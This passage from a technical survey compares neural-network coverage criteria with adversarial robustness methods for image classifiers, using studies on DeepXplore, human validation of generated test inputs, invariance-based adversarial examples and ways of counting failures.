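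The two measures also require very different numbers of inputs for full coverage. A single input could in principle activate every neuron. For multisection coverage, each input covers at most one section per neuron, so with the $k = 1{,}000$ sections per neuron used in *NPC*'s experiments, full coverage takes at least 1,000 inputs. *NPC* argues that a coarse measure can reach its maximum while some of the network's decision logic remains untested, and that a fine one requires a huge number of inputs, many of which trigger nearly the same logic.

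### DeepXplore's own figures

Pei and colleagues found that DeepXplore's inputs achieved 33.2% higher neuron coverage than adversarial inputs and 34.4% higher than ordinary test inputs, so the adversarial changes added very little coverage. But DeepXplore, unlike the attack, searches for inputs that raise coverage, so the comparison mainly confirms that its search works.

A second experiment is more informative because it compares runs with and without the coverage term. Pei and colleagues drew 2,000 MNIST seeds and ran DeepXplore with $\lambda_2 = 1$ and with $\lambda_2 = 0$, which removes the term. They did this three times.

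| Run | Coverage term | Disagreements found | Neuron coverage | Average distance from seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 871 | 69.4% | 237.9 |
| 1 | On | 776 | 70.6% | 283.3 |
| 2 | Off | 789 | 66.7% | 194.6 |
| 2 | On | 680 | 67.8% | 253.2 |
| 3 | Off | 734 | 68.9% | 170.8 |
| 3 | On | 658 | 70.2% | 182.7 |

With the coverage term on, DeepXplore found between 10% and 14% fewer disagreements, and coverage rose by little more than one percentage point. The term therefore probably doesn't explain much of the 33.2% advantage over adversarial inputs. The large changes in brightness that DeepXplore allows are a more likely explanation, but the two experiments used different settings, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

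Pei and colleagues accepted finding fewer failures because a tester can make many failures out of one by changing it slightly, which makes a raw count a poor measure of a test's quality. They measured diversity instead, as the sum of all pixel changes between a generated picture and its seed (the last column of the table). This is a strange measure of diversity because DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole picture in these runs, so the distance reflects little more than the change in brightness. Ten copies of a digit, all darkened by the same large amount, would score as highly diverse even though they are identical.

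Their better evidence comes from a digit network with 268 neurons, of which a picture activates about 84. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two pictures of different digits shared 45.9. Neuron coverage therefore responds to variety in the test set, at least variety of class. But a tester who only wants every class represented could count the labels of her seed inputs without access to the neurons.

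Coverage also soon stops guiding the search, because once every neuron being counted has been activated, there are none left to target, even if many failures remain. Pei and colleagues excluded fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate, and DeepXplore then reached 100% neuron coverage on three ImageNet networks in about 45 seconds each, starting from 35 seeds.

### Whether coverage goes with errors or with robustness

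Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made the earliest direct criticism in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. A coverage criterion divides the possible activity of a network into many small regions. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples fell throughout these regions, while natural images fell in very few of them. They concluded that earlier tools probably succeeded because of the adversarial part of the search, with very little contribution from coverage. DeepXplore's results with the coverage term switched off fit that explanation well.

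*NPC* reports that Li and colleagues also compared test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of misclassified natural pictures. Coverage didn't reliably show which sets contained more errors.

The first finding could also be used to defend coverage. If every region contains adversarial examples, a search that visits many regions can collect failures from all of them, whereas an attack might keep returning to a few. This argument is fair, but it assumes that failures from different regions have different causes. In the four-neuron example, a slightly darker copy of $x_3$ could lower A's output from 0.6 to 0.45 and so enter a new section, without changing why the network is wrong.

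In the largest of these studies, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage predicts robustness. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each one with FGSM and two other methods, then retrained it separately on the results of each attack, producing 75 more networks. For all 100 networks, they computed eight coverage measures on the original test set, along with measures of robustness. One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates the minimum change an attacker must make to an image to change its predicted label, so a higher score means a more robust network.

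Dong and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Neuron coverage correlated with the CLEVER score, a measure of robustness, at between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, a value of −0.2 means that the two measures rank 40% of pairs in the same order and 60% in opposite orders. If anything, higher neuron coverage went with slightly lower robustness. Of the eight coverage measures, only strong neuron activation coverage showed a positive correlation, a weak one on CIFAR-10. The paper reports no other positive link between coverage and robustness, including with its second robustness measure, the Lipschitz constant.

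These figures rule out using coverage as a stand-in for robustness. They are much weaker evidence on whether coverage leads to varied failures, because Dong and colleagues compared different networks on a fixed test set, whereas a tester tries new tests on a single network. Coverage on a fixed test set depends heavily on the network's design. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, the same 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three related networks, all of which classified over 98% of the images correctly.

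Two sets of 100 failures on the same network can differ in diversity. One might contain 100 versions of a single mistake, such as reading a 4 as a 9, while the other contains ten different kinds of mistake. The network's robustness is the same in both cases, but a measure that scored the second set higher would be useful to a developer even if it didn't predict robustness. A weak correlation between coverage and robustness is therefore compatible with the claim that coverage leads the search to more diverse failures.

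Dong and colleagues also varied the tests. They added each network's adversarial examples to its test set, recorded how much coverage rose, and compared the rise with the change in robustness after retraining. The only correlation they found was a negative one, between the CLEVER score and a coverage measure based on the most active neurons in each layer. This counts against the idea that inputs which raise coverage are especially useful for repairing a network. However, all the added inputs came from attacks. The study didn't run a coverage-guided search, which might have produced different inputs.

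### Attacks with and without a coverage term

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim much more directly. They took two established attacks, PGD and C&W, which look for a small change to an input that causes an error, and added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage. Each attack is otherwise unchanged, so any difference in the results must come from rewarding coverage.

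They judged the resulting test sets by the number of defects, how natural the pictures looked, and output impartiality. Output impartiality is based on the entropy of the predicted labels, so it is highest when the predictions spread evenly over all classes and zero when every picture receives the same label. If higher coverage makes failures more diverse, it should also raise output impartiality.

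Harel-Canada and colleagues found that, in most configurations, higher neuron coverage came with fewer defects, less natural images and predictions more biased towards certain classes. DeepXplore's own runs also produced fewer defects when coverage was higher. A plausible reason in both cases is that the search has to compromise between two goals, because the step that activates an idle neuron is often not the one that would cause an error.

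The increase in bias is the strongest evidence against the claim, since it shows a decline in diversity itself, at least in the kind that is easiest to observe. It isn't conclusive, because output impartiality is a crude measure. A network may misclassify two pictures as dogs for unrelated reasons, and only a method that groups failures by cause could tell these failures apart. The experiment also used only small pictures, from MNIST and CIFAR, and tested neuron coverage but none of the finer criteria.

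In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared two complete methods, coverage-guided search and PGD. They found coverage-guided search less effective both at exposing defects and at providing examples that make a network more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) set out to replicate this result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

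Comparing a coverage-guided fuzzer such as DeepHunter with PGD is relevant to a developer choosing between the two tools, but it is less useful for deciding whether coverage explains the fuzzer's worse results. The fuzzer uses neither PGD's gradient nor its objective, so it could do worse even if coverage were a good guide. Harel-Canada and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a coverage term to PGD.

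In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) later studied a more realistic task than image classification, testing a network that finds people in pictures of crowds. They changed the pictures with ordinary transformations or an attack, and counted a bug whenever the detector's precision fell below a set fraction of its precision on the original. In a second version, a changed picture also had to have higher coverage than its original. They repeated this with three coverage measures.

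The method exposed several thousand bugs. Retraining on them improved the detector by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the kind of change, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the coverage condition helped. Their condition is weaker than the one testers usually mean. It compares each picture only with its own original, so a thousand bugs that all activate the same few extra neurons would all meet it. The experiment shows that coverage is a poor filter for useful bugs, but it didn't test a search that records what earlier tests have covered and looks for the rest.

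Pavlitskaya and colleagues measured neuron coverage on sets of images and found that attacked images had the highest coverage, above unaltered ones. Coverage can evidently rise as a by-product of looking for failures, so a rise in coverage doesn't show that it guided the search.

### Criteria based on how the network decides

Defenders of coverage can answer that these experiments condemn particular criteria, above all neuron coverage, which treats every neuron alike. *NPC* accepts the criticism of earlier measures and tries to count only the neurons that matter for a decision. It does this in four steps:

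1. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation takes the score of the predicted label and distributes it backwards through the network, so that every neuron receives a share. In each layer, the neurons with the largest shares form the critical set: enough of them to account for more than a chosen fraction of the score, such as 80%. The critical sets of all layers make up the picture's decision path.
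2. The program extracts a path for every training picture, then groups the pictures that receive the same label into a few clusters with similar paths.
3. Each cluster gets one representative path, made of the neurons that appear in most of its members' paths.
4. For a new picture, the program compares its path with the representative paths for the predicted label, layer by layer. It divides the possible similarities, from 0 to 1, into equal buckets and records which bucket each comparison falls into.

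In the third of these steps the threshold for "most" is a setting, between 60% and 90% in the experiments. The similarity between a picture's critical set $s$ and the representative set $\hat{s}$ is the number of neurons they share divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|s \cap \hat{s}|}{|s \cup \hat{s}|}$$

If neurons A and C are critical for a new picture and the representative path contains A and B, the two sets share one neuron out of three, so $J = 1/3$, which falls into the second of four buckets. Structure-based path coverage is the fraction of all buckets, across every class, cluster and layer, that the test set has reached. A second version also uses the neurons' output values.

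These paths reflect how the network makes its predictions. On one CIFAR-10 network, the critical sets contained 13.3% of the neurons in each layer on average. Zeroing their outputs changed every prediction, while zeroing the outputs of all the other neurons changed only 1.5% of predictions. Neuron coverage has no comparable justification, since an active neuron may not affect the prediction.

*NPC* replaces 1% to 10% of a set of 1,000 correctly classified pictures with misclassified ones, either natural errors or PGD examples, and measures how coverage changes. Path coverage mostly rises with the number of errors. For three of the five networks, k-multisection coverage falls as PGD examples replace ordinary pictures. On those networks, maximising k-multisection coverage would steer a search away from the inputs that an attack finds.

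The evidence on diversity is a correlation between coverage and output impartiality. For test sets of 500 pictures, the correlation averages 0.871 for structure-based path coverage, 0.534 for k-multisection coverage, and zero for neuron coverage at all four thresholds. For sets of 100, the path coverage figure drops to 0.612, and on one network it is slightly negative. *NPC* explains that in some of the small sets, nearly all the pictures received the same label but still followed many different paths. This may be a weakness of small samples, as the paper suggests. It could equally mean that path coverage detects differences between failures that the labels don't show, which a tester would want.

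The correlation doesn't show that searching for path coverage produces diverse failures. The test sets came from the tool of Harel-Canada and colleagues, which extends PGD and C&W with a term that encourages diversity. An attack produced the varied failures, and path coverage was only measured afterwards. Adding a term for varied labels to an attack is a simpler way to get them than searching for a correlated measure such as path coverage.

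The criterion in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) also aims to be selective. It takes the most important neurons in a layer, groups their outputs on the training data into clusters, and counts how many clusters the tests reach. The paper presents this count as a measure of semantic diversity, meaning variety in what the pictures show. In the comparison by *NPC*, the measure's correlation with output impartiality averaged 0.298 for sets of 100 and 0.227 for sets of 500, but the version tested was a reimplementation by researchers who had proposed a competing measure.

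Surprise adequacy measures how far a new input's pattern of activity lies from the patterns that the training data produced, and a good test set should include inputs at many distances. Dong and colleagues included two versions of it among their eight measures, and neither predicted robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) is more favourable to coverage than the other studies. It separates structural criteria, which count neurons or connections, from non-structural ones and concludes that the two kinds complement each other.

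Testers can also measure diversity without looking inside the network. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that structural measures are burdensome because developers retrain their networks repeatedly and must measure each new version again. They recommend combining these measures with ones that don't depend on the implementation. A black-box measure also suits the comparison here because testers can apply it in the same way to failures from an attack and from a test generator, and neither method will have optimised for it unless someone builds it into the search.

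Researchers could test this directly by giving an attack and a coverage-guided search the same network, seeds, allowed set and computing time, then comparing the kinds of failure each finds. That would settle more than another correlation. The experiment with modified attacks is the closest to such a test, and its result for neuron coverage is negative. It is still a reasonable hypothesis that path coverage and the other selective criteria lead to different failures, but it has not been directly tested.

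This assessment applies to image networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) also concerns images, and it still justifies coverage by analogy with code coverage in ordinary software. Language models would need separate evidence and modified definitions of coverage. *NPC* names recurrent networks as a difficulty for its method because they run for a variable number of steps. A language model likewise produces its answer one piece of text at a time, so a tester would first have to decide whether activity at any one step is enough to count a neuron as covered. If so, a few long answers might cover almost every neuron.

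## Whether a generated input is a real failure

However a tool guides its search, it usually judges the network's answer to a changed picture $x'$ by the seed's label $y$, and nobody has checked that $y$ still fits. The network is only wrong if its answer differs from what people would say $x'$ shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write $\mathcal{O}(x')$ for this human answer, which is either a label or the symbol $\bot$ for a picture that nobody can label. There are three possibilities:

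- $\mathcal{O}(x') = y$. People still see the seed's label, so the input is valid and the failure is real.
- $\mathcal{O}(x')$ is some other label. The input is valid, but it now shows something else, and the network may be right.
- $\mathcal{O}(x') = \bot$. The input is invalid, so the network had no right answer to give.

### Four substitutes for a human label

A search produces more pictures than people can label, so both fields rely on substitutes for human labeling. Each substitute misclassifies some valid behavior as failure.

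Robustness researchers mostly assume that a small enough change to an input leaves its correct label the same. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A network that classifies the altered image as a 5 is right, but an evaluation that allows 20 changed pixels would count that classification as an error.

Testers often assume that a transformation, such as a change in brightness, keeps the input's correct label. Riccio and Tonella (2022) found in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that DeepXplore's brightness changes left some digits almost completely white or black. Under that assumption, any answer to a nearly blank picture counts as an error unless it matches the seed's label.

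Differential testing requires no assumption about an input's correct label, except that one exists. Suppose two animal classifiers receive a photograph of a car. Both have to name an animal, and if one answers "dog" and the other "cat", the tester records a failure. *DiffGAN* lists invalid inputs as a difficulty for differential testing for this reason. Differential testing also misses many real failures. The same paper cites an MNIST experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial examples were useful for differential testing.

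Tools that use a generative model to keep pictures realistic can still produce a picture of the wrong thing. Riccio and Tonella used one such tool to generate misclassified pictures of the house number 5, and it produced one that people read as a 1. If the network also classifies that picture as a 1, the tool has reported a correct answer as a failure.

### Five test generators judged by people

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens. They used three classification tasks: MNIST, ImageNet, and SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. They ran five test generators:

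- DeepXplore, which they modified to test one network instead of comparing several, changes the brightness or adds patches.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise, guided by the network's output and by neuron coverage.
- Sinvad changes the list of numbers from which a generative model draws a picture.
- Feature Perturbations changes values inside a generative model, after its first few layers.
- DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector outline, moves the outline's control points and draws the digit again. It has no suitable outline for photographs, so it sat out ImageNet.

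Each tool produced 100 misclassified pictures for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. The intended label was always "5" for digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing site. Two assessors saw each picture, and each either chose a label or said that the picture didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

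In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining pictures that people could label, and "same label" is the share of valid pictures that kept the intended label.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: same label | SVHN: valid | SVHN: same label | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
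| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Validity is a poor indicator of whether a failure is real, so ranking tools by validity can lead a developer to choose the wrong one. Sinvad's house numbers were 90% valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% of the pictures were real failures (0.90 × 0.09). DeepXplore made fewer valid house numbers, yet about 61% of its pictures were real failures.

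Some of these figures are probably too favourable. For DeepXplore's house numbers, the two assessors agreed on only 68 of 100 pictures and found 52 of those 68 valid. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that a person can label with confidence, and a picture that two assessors disagree about hardly meets that definition. Counting the disputed pictures as invalid would lower the share from 77% to 52%. Sinvad's 60% on ImageNet is 6 of the 10 pictures that the assessors agreed on, and they disagreed about another 10.

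The tools may not have caused all of the lost labels. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, so it is odd that half of its house numbers stopped looking like a 5. SVHN photographs are blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread unaltered ones too. The surveys included no unaltered seeds for comparison.

### Filters that learn what the training data look like

A year earlier, testers had begun to filter out invalid inputs automatically. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE) for this. In a VAE, one network compresses a picture into a few numbers and a second network rebuilds the picture from them. A VAE trained on digits rebuilds digits well and most other pictures badly. Their VAE output a probability distribution for every pixel, and they computed how probable the original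 picture was under these distributions. They called a picture invalid if this reconstruction probability fell below a threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers gave the VAE unaltered digits and pictures of clothes, and chose the value that best separated the two. The filter's error rates on this task were at most 1.42%. For house numbers, with photographs of animals and vehicles in place of clothes, the highest was 6.19%. However, telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than judging a slightly damaged digit.

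On average, the filter rejected 42% of the inputs from three test generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. It rejected every input from DeepConcolic, which adapts a method for exploring the paths through ordinary programs. On one MNIST network, 100 valid DeepXplore inputs covered 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised coverage to 81%. Across all networks, tools and coverage measures, the invalid inputs covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. A search that maximises coverage may therefore favour inputs with no right answer.

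Distribution-aware testing puts the filter inside the search. Write $J(x)$ for the test generator's own objective and $p(x)$ for the reconstruction probability. The program then uses gradient ascent to increase

$$J(x) + \lambda\, p(x)$$

and keeps an input only if the network fails on it and $p(x)$ is above the threshold. With DeepXplore's objective, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST as DeepXplore followed by the filter, and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

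These gains show that the search can produce inputs that pass the filter, but the same VAE guided the search and filtered the results, and no people checked them. The share of inputs rejected also depends on which generative model is used. The VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's inputs for three of four MNIST networks and under 1% for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's inputs for all four.

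Riccio and Tonella later compared their human assessors' judgments with those of this filter and of SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but doesn't need a set of invalid examples. On average, the two filters accepted 84% of the generated inputs and agreed with people 78% of the time, but some results were much worse. For example, the filter of Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore MNIST pictures that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't. MNIST backgrounds are completely black, so digits on a grey background differ from the VAE's training data. A nearly blank picture may pass because it is easy to reconstruct.

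On house numbers, both filters rejected all 46 DeepJanus pictures that people could read, because the tool draws them in black and white. On ImageNet, they accepted everything, including four Sinvad pictures that people couldn't recognise, because ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost any picture.

A filter may discard the inputs that a developer most needs to test, namely readable pictures unlike those in the training data. Dola and colleagues reasonably suggest running the filter in the finished product as well, so that the product returns an error for any picture the filter rejects and the network's answer does no harm. But the product would then refuse many readable digits, and in a product without the filter, the network would still have to label them.

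Neither filter checks whether the label has changed. Both accepted every house-number image Sinvad generated, though only about one in ten still showed a 5.

### Changing learned features instead of pixels

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method that Riccio and Tonella call Feature Perturbations. It uses a conditional GAN, which draws a picture of whatever class the user names, so the seed comes with a label. The early layers of such a network mostly control what the picture contains, such as an object's shape and position, while the later ones control edges and colours. Dunn and colleagues add a small number to each output of the first six of the GAN's 18 layers:

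$$g'_i(o) = g_i(o) + p_i$$

Here $g_i$ is layer $i$, $o$ is its input and $p_i$ is the change. The program starts with every $p_i$ at zero and follows the gradient until the tested network makes a confident mistake.

Dunn and colleagues require the total size of the changes, $\|p\|_2$, to stay below a limit $\varepsilon$ to preserve the label, which makes their method a norm-bounded attack on the GAN's features instead of the pixels. In practice they didn't need to enforce the limit, because the search usually found a failure while the changes were still small. Even so, all 1,000 test pictures they measured were further from their seeds in pixel distance than the usual limits for adversarial examples allow.

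Dunn and colleagues tried the method on networks with known faults. They retrained one network on pictures in which castles always had cloudy skies and palaces had clear ones. When the search altered generated pictures of palaces until the network classified them as castles, the sky became visibly cloudier in 67% of the tests. Across eight such faults, the share of tests that revealed the fault ranged from 9% to 94%. Dunn and colleagues judged the results themselves by looking at the pictures. They argue that methods limited to imperceptible changes could never expose such faults.

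Another experiment suggests that these failures differ from those of ordinary attacks. Dunn and colleagues made tests for a standard ImageNet network and gave them to a second network, adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ changes. The second network classified 56% of the pixel-based tests correctly, but only 27% of the feature-based ones. Changed labels don't explain the whole gap. In the same group's earlier paper, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), people judged that about 80% of such tests kept their label. Even if the other 20% had all counted as errors, accuracy on the rest would be 27/80, or about 34%. The feature-based changes were also much larger in pixel distance, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

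The 80% figure doesn't hold for other datasets. Riccio and Tonella found that the same method preserved the labels of only 54% of valid MNIST digits and 46% of valid house-number images, though it preserved the labels of all the pizza images. Some of the class pairs that Dunn and colleagues used, such as "coffee mug" and "cup", would also be hard for people to tell apart.

Dunn and colleagues do not think test images need to be realistic. If adding clouds to an odd-looking but recognisable palace makes the network classify it as a castle, then the network is relying on the wrong feature. Distribution-aware testing might discard that image. Dunn and colleagues have the better argument here, because the mistake is useful to know about even if no one ever photographs such a palace.

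### Small changes that alter the true label

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure within a norm bound. In the usual kind, a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the network changes its answer although the true label stays the same. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the network gives the same answer. Standard evaluations can't find the second kind because they count an unchanged answer as correct.

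To make such examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues searched the training set for the digit of another class that most resembled the seed after small rotations and shifts, then moved the seed towards it as far as the norm bound allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

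| Largest change per pixel | How made | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Careless labelling is unlikely to explain this result. All assessors agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes within the 0.3 bound. On digits whose label had changed at that bound, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while the adversarially trained network never did. Training against norm-bounded changes had made it insensitive to changes that people notice.

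Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical proof of robustness. The proof guarantees that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel will alter a correct answer. The network's labels matched people's labels on only 12% of the 50 digits edited by hand within that limit. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when the edit has turned the digit into something else.

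A better distance can't remove this problem entirely. An ideal distance would place every picture with the seed's label closer to the seed than any picture with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. Their argument covers any distance, so it also applies to the limit that Dunn and colleagues set on changes to a GAN's features.

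The practical risk depends on the size of the bound. Dunn and colleagues give 3 as the usual $\ell_2$ limit for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues needed changes of 19 and 22 to replace the whole object in their ImageNet examples, such as a goldfinch with a pineapple. Usual limits are therefore much safer for photographs than 0.3 or 0.4 is for MNIST. They aren't perfectly safe, because Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 per pixel that made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

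### Unrestricted adversarial examples and diffusion models

Some robustness researchers dropped the norm bound. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people can label but the network gets wrong, however far it is from a seed. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) produced such images with a generative model and counted an attack as successful only if crowdsourced labels contradicted the network. When tested on MNIST digits, the same crowdsourcing method gave the correct label for 99.6% of them. The paper avoided datasets such as CIFAR-10 because their labels are more ambiguous.

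*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) asked three people to label each of 4,800 generated pictures of scenes and objects. The majority chose the intended label for 99.2% of the pictures, so reliable labels are possible without a norm bound. When workers judged whether pictures were real or generated, they took the adversarial ones for real almost as often as unaltered generated pictures. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) offered other researchers a toolbox for running such human evaluations.

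Recent test generators use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared them with GANs and VAEs, and checked whether the generated pictures kept their original labels. GANs did best on MNIST and SVHN, but diffusion models did best on more complex pictures, keeping up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, diffusion models kept more than 86% of labels for pizzas but only a little over half for teddy bears. Riccio and Tonella tested only pizzas on ImageNet, so their results there may not hold for other classes.

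In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) start from random noise instead of a seed picture. They leave the diffusion model unchanged and train a new, small helper network for each test. The helper adjusts the diffusion model's intermediate values until the finished picture makes the tested network fail. Human raters judged the results up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier generators. But a realistic picture can still fail to keep its label, as Sinvad's house numbers showed.

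*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reduces the number of bad tests by keeping a generative model closer to its typical outputs. On MNIST, this raised the share of tests that passed a human check from 44% to 80%. The evidence is thin, since there were only two assessors and the 44% is 11 out of 25 pictures. Staying close to typical outputs probably also makes the tests less varied.

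### Which field handled the question better

For small changes, robustness research had the better way to judge whether a generated input is a real failure. Its norm bound is explicit, so critics could test it, and Tramèr and colleagues showed exactly where it fails. DLFuzz, the generator closest to an ordinary adversarial attack, had the highest share of valid inputs on all three of Riccio and Tonella's tasks, even though testing researchers often criticised adversarial changes as unrealistic. DeepXplore allowed larger changes and did worse. Riccio and Tonella suggest that tools of this kind should stop once a picture is too far from its seed, for example in Euclidean distance. Such a limit would be a norm bound like the one robustness researchers had used since 2013.

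For larger changes, neither field has found a reliable automatic substitute for human judgment. Robustness researchers asked people to check their generated pictures in 2018, four years before Riccio and Tonella's comparison, and Tramèr and colleagues included unaltered pictures as a control. Riccio and Tonella compared very different tools on the same tasks and showed that validity and label preservation can differ sharply. Human checks are still not universal in either field. The standard attacks rely on the norm bound alone, and *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* compared four generators in 2025 using four automatic measures, without having people judge what the pictures show.

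## Bug counts and attack success rates

After people discard the invalid inputs, researchers summarize a tool's remaining failures as a number. Testing papers often report how many failures a tool found, while robustness papers report an attack success rate. These two measures can rank the same pair of tools in opposite orders.

### What each measure depends on

Let $X$ be the set of seeds that the network classifies correctly, $y$ the label of a seed $x$, and $G(x)$ the inputs that a tool generates from that seed. The failure count is

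$$\text{count} = \sum_{x \in X} \big|\{x' \in G(x) : f(x') \neq y\}\big|$$

and the attack success rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X : f(x') \neq y \text{ for at least one } x' \in G(x)\}\big|}{|X|}$$

A bug count has no practical upper limit because a tool can turn one failure into many. Doubling the running time can therefore double the count without exposing anything new. The count also depends on when a tool moves on from a seed input. DeepXplore does so after finding one failure, whereas a fuzzer may return to the same seed hundreds of times.

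The attack success rate can't exceed 100%, and further failures from the same seed don't raise it. It depends on the allowed set, because a larger $\varepsilon$ gives the attack more pictures to choose from. It also depends on the strength of the attack. A seed is vulnerable if any input in its allowed set fails, but an attack examines only a few of those inputs. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of vulnerable seeds, and a low rate may mean either a robust network or a weak attack.

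### Two tools and 100 seeds

Suppose a developer runs two tools on the same 100 correctly classified seeds. Tool A generates 10,000 inputs and returns 5,000 failing ones, all made from 10 of the seeds. Tool B generates 6,000 inputs and returns 60 failing ones, each made from a different seed.

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing inputs | 5,000 | 60 |
| Share of seeds with a failure | 10% | 60% |
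| Share of generated inputs that fail | 50% | 1% |

A found about 83 times as many failures as B, but B succeeded on 60% of the seeds and A on only 10%. Adding the counts would give 5,060, which mainly reflects how long A ran. If both tools search the same allowed set, the developer can combine their results seed by seed and will have failures for between 60 and 70 seeds, depending on how far the two groups overlap. The other seeds may be vulnerable too, because both tools may have missed failing inputs.

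Neither measure shows how many different causes the failures have. All 60 of B's failures might come from one weakness, such as reading any digit with a thin stroke as a 1. The failures from A's 10 seeds might come from that same weakness or from ten different ones.

Some papers also call the measure in the last row of the table the attack success rate, which causes confusion. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* uses that name for the share of generated inputs that fail, and calls the share of seeds with a failure the defect detection rate. For DeepHunter on CIFAR-10, 5.97% of generated inputs fail and 72.04% of seeds have a failure. If every generated input failed independently with a probability of 5.97%, about 21 inputs per seed would be enough to find a failure for 72% of the seeds. Real seeds differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why both figures can be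 correct. A reader who took 5.97% for an attack success rate in the usual sense would greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

To convert a count into a rate, a reader needs to know how many seeds the tool tried, how many of them the network classified correctly at the start, and how many of those produced at least one valid failure. Papers that omit the last number sometimes give enough information for a range. If a tool reports $F$ failures from $n$ correctly classified seeds and returns at most $m$ failures per seed, the number of broken seeds $B$ satisfies

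$$\frac{F}{m} \le B \le \min(n, F)$$

Tool A has a limit of 500 failures per seed, so from its count of 5,000 alone, $B$ could be anything from 10 to 100, and the success rate anything from 10% to 100%. Tool B has a limit of one failure per seed, so its $B$ is exactly 60.

The resulting rate also needs a stated set of allowed changes to the input. DeepXplore's best result on ImageNet was 1,996 disagreements from 2,000 seeds. The tool moves on from each seed after one disagreement, so 99.8% of the seeds produced one. This figure isn't comparable with the success rate of a norm-bounded attack, because the change in brightness had no limit. The seeds also had no labels, so the networks may have misclassified some of them from the start.

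### Estimating the number of faults

Software testers distinguish a failure, which is a wrong output, from a fault, which is the defect behind it. In an ordinary program, one faulty line can cause millions of failures, and the tester wants to find the line. A neural network has no such line. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures:

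1. They run VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, on every misclassified picture and record the features it computes.
2. They add the picture's correct label and the wrong label that the tested network gave it.
3. They compress this long list of numbers into fewer dimensions.
4. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of pictures, and each group counts as one fault.

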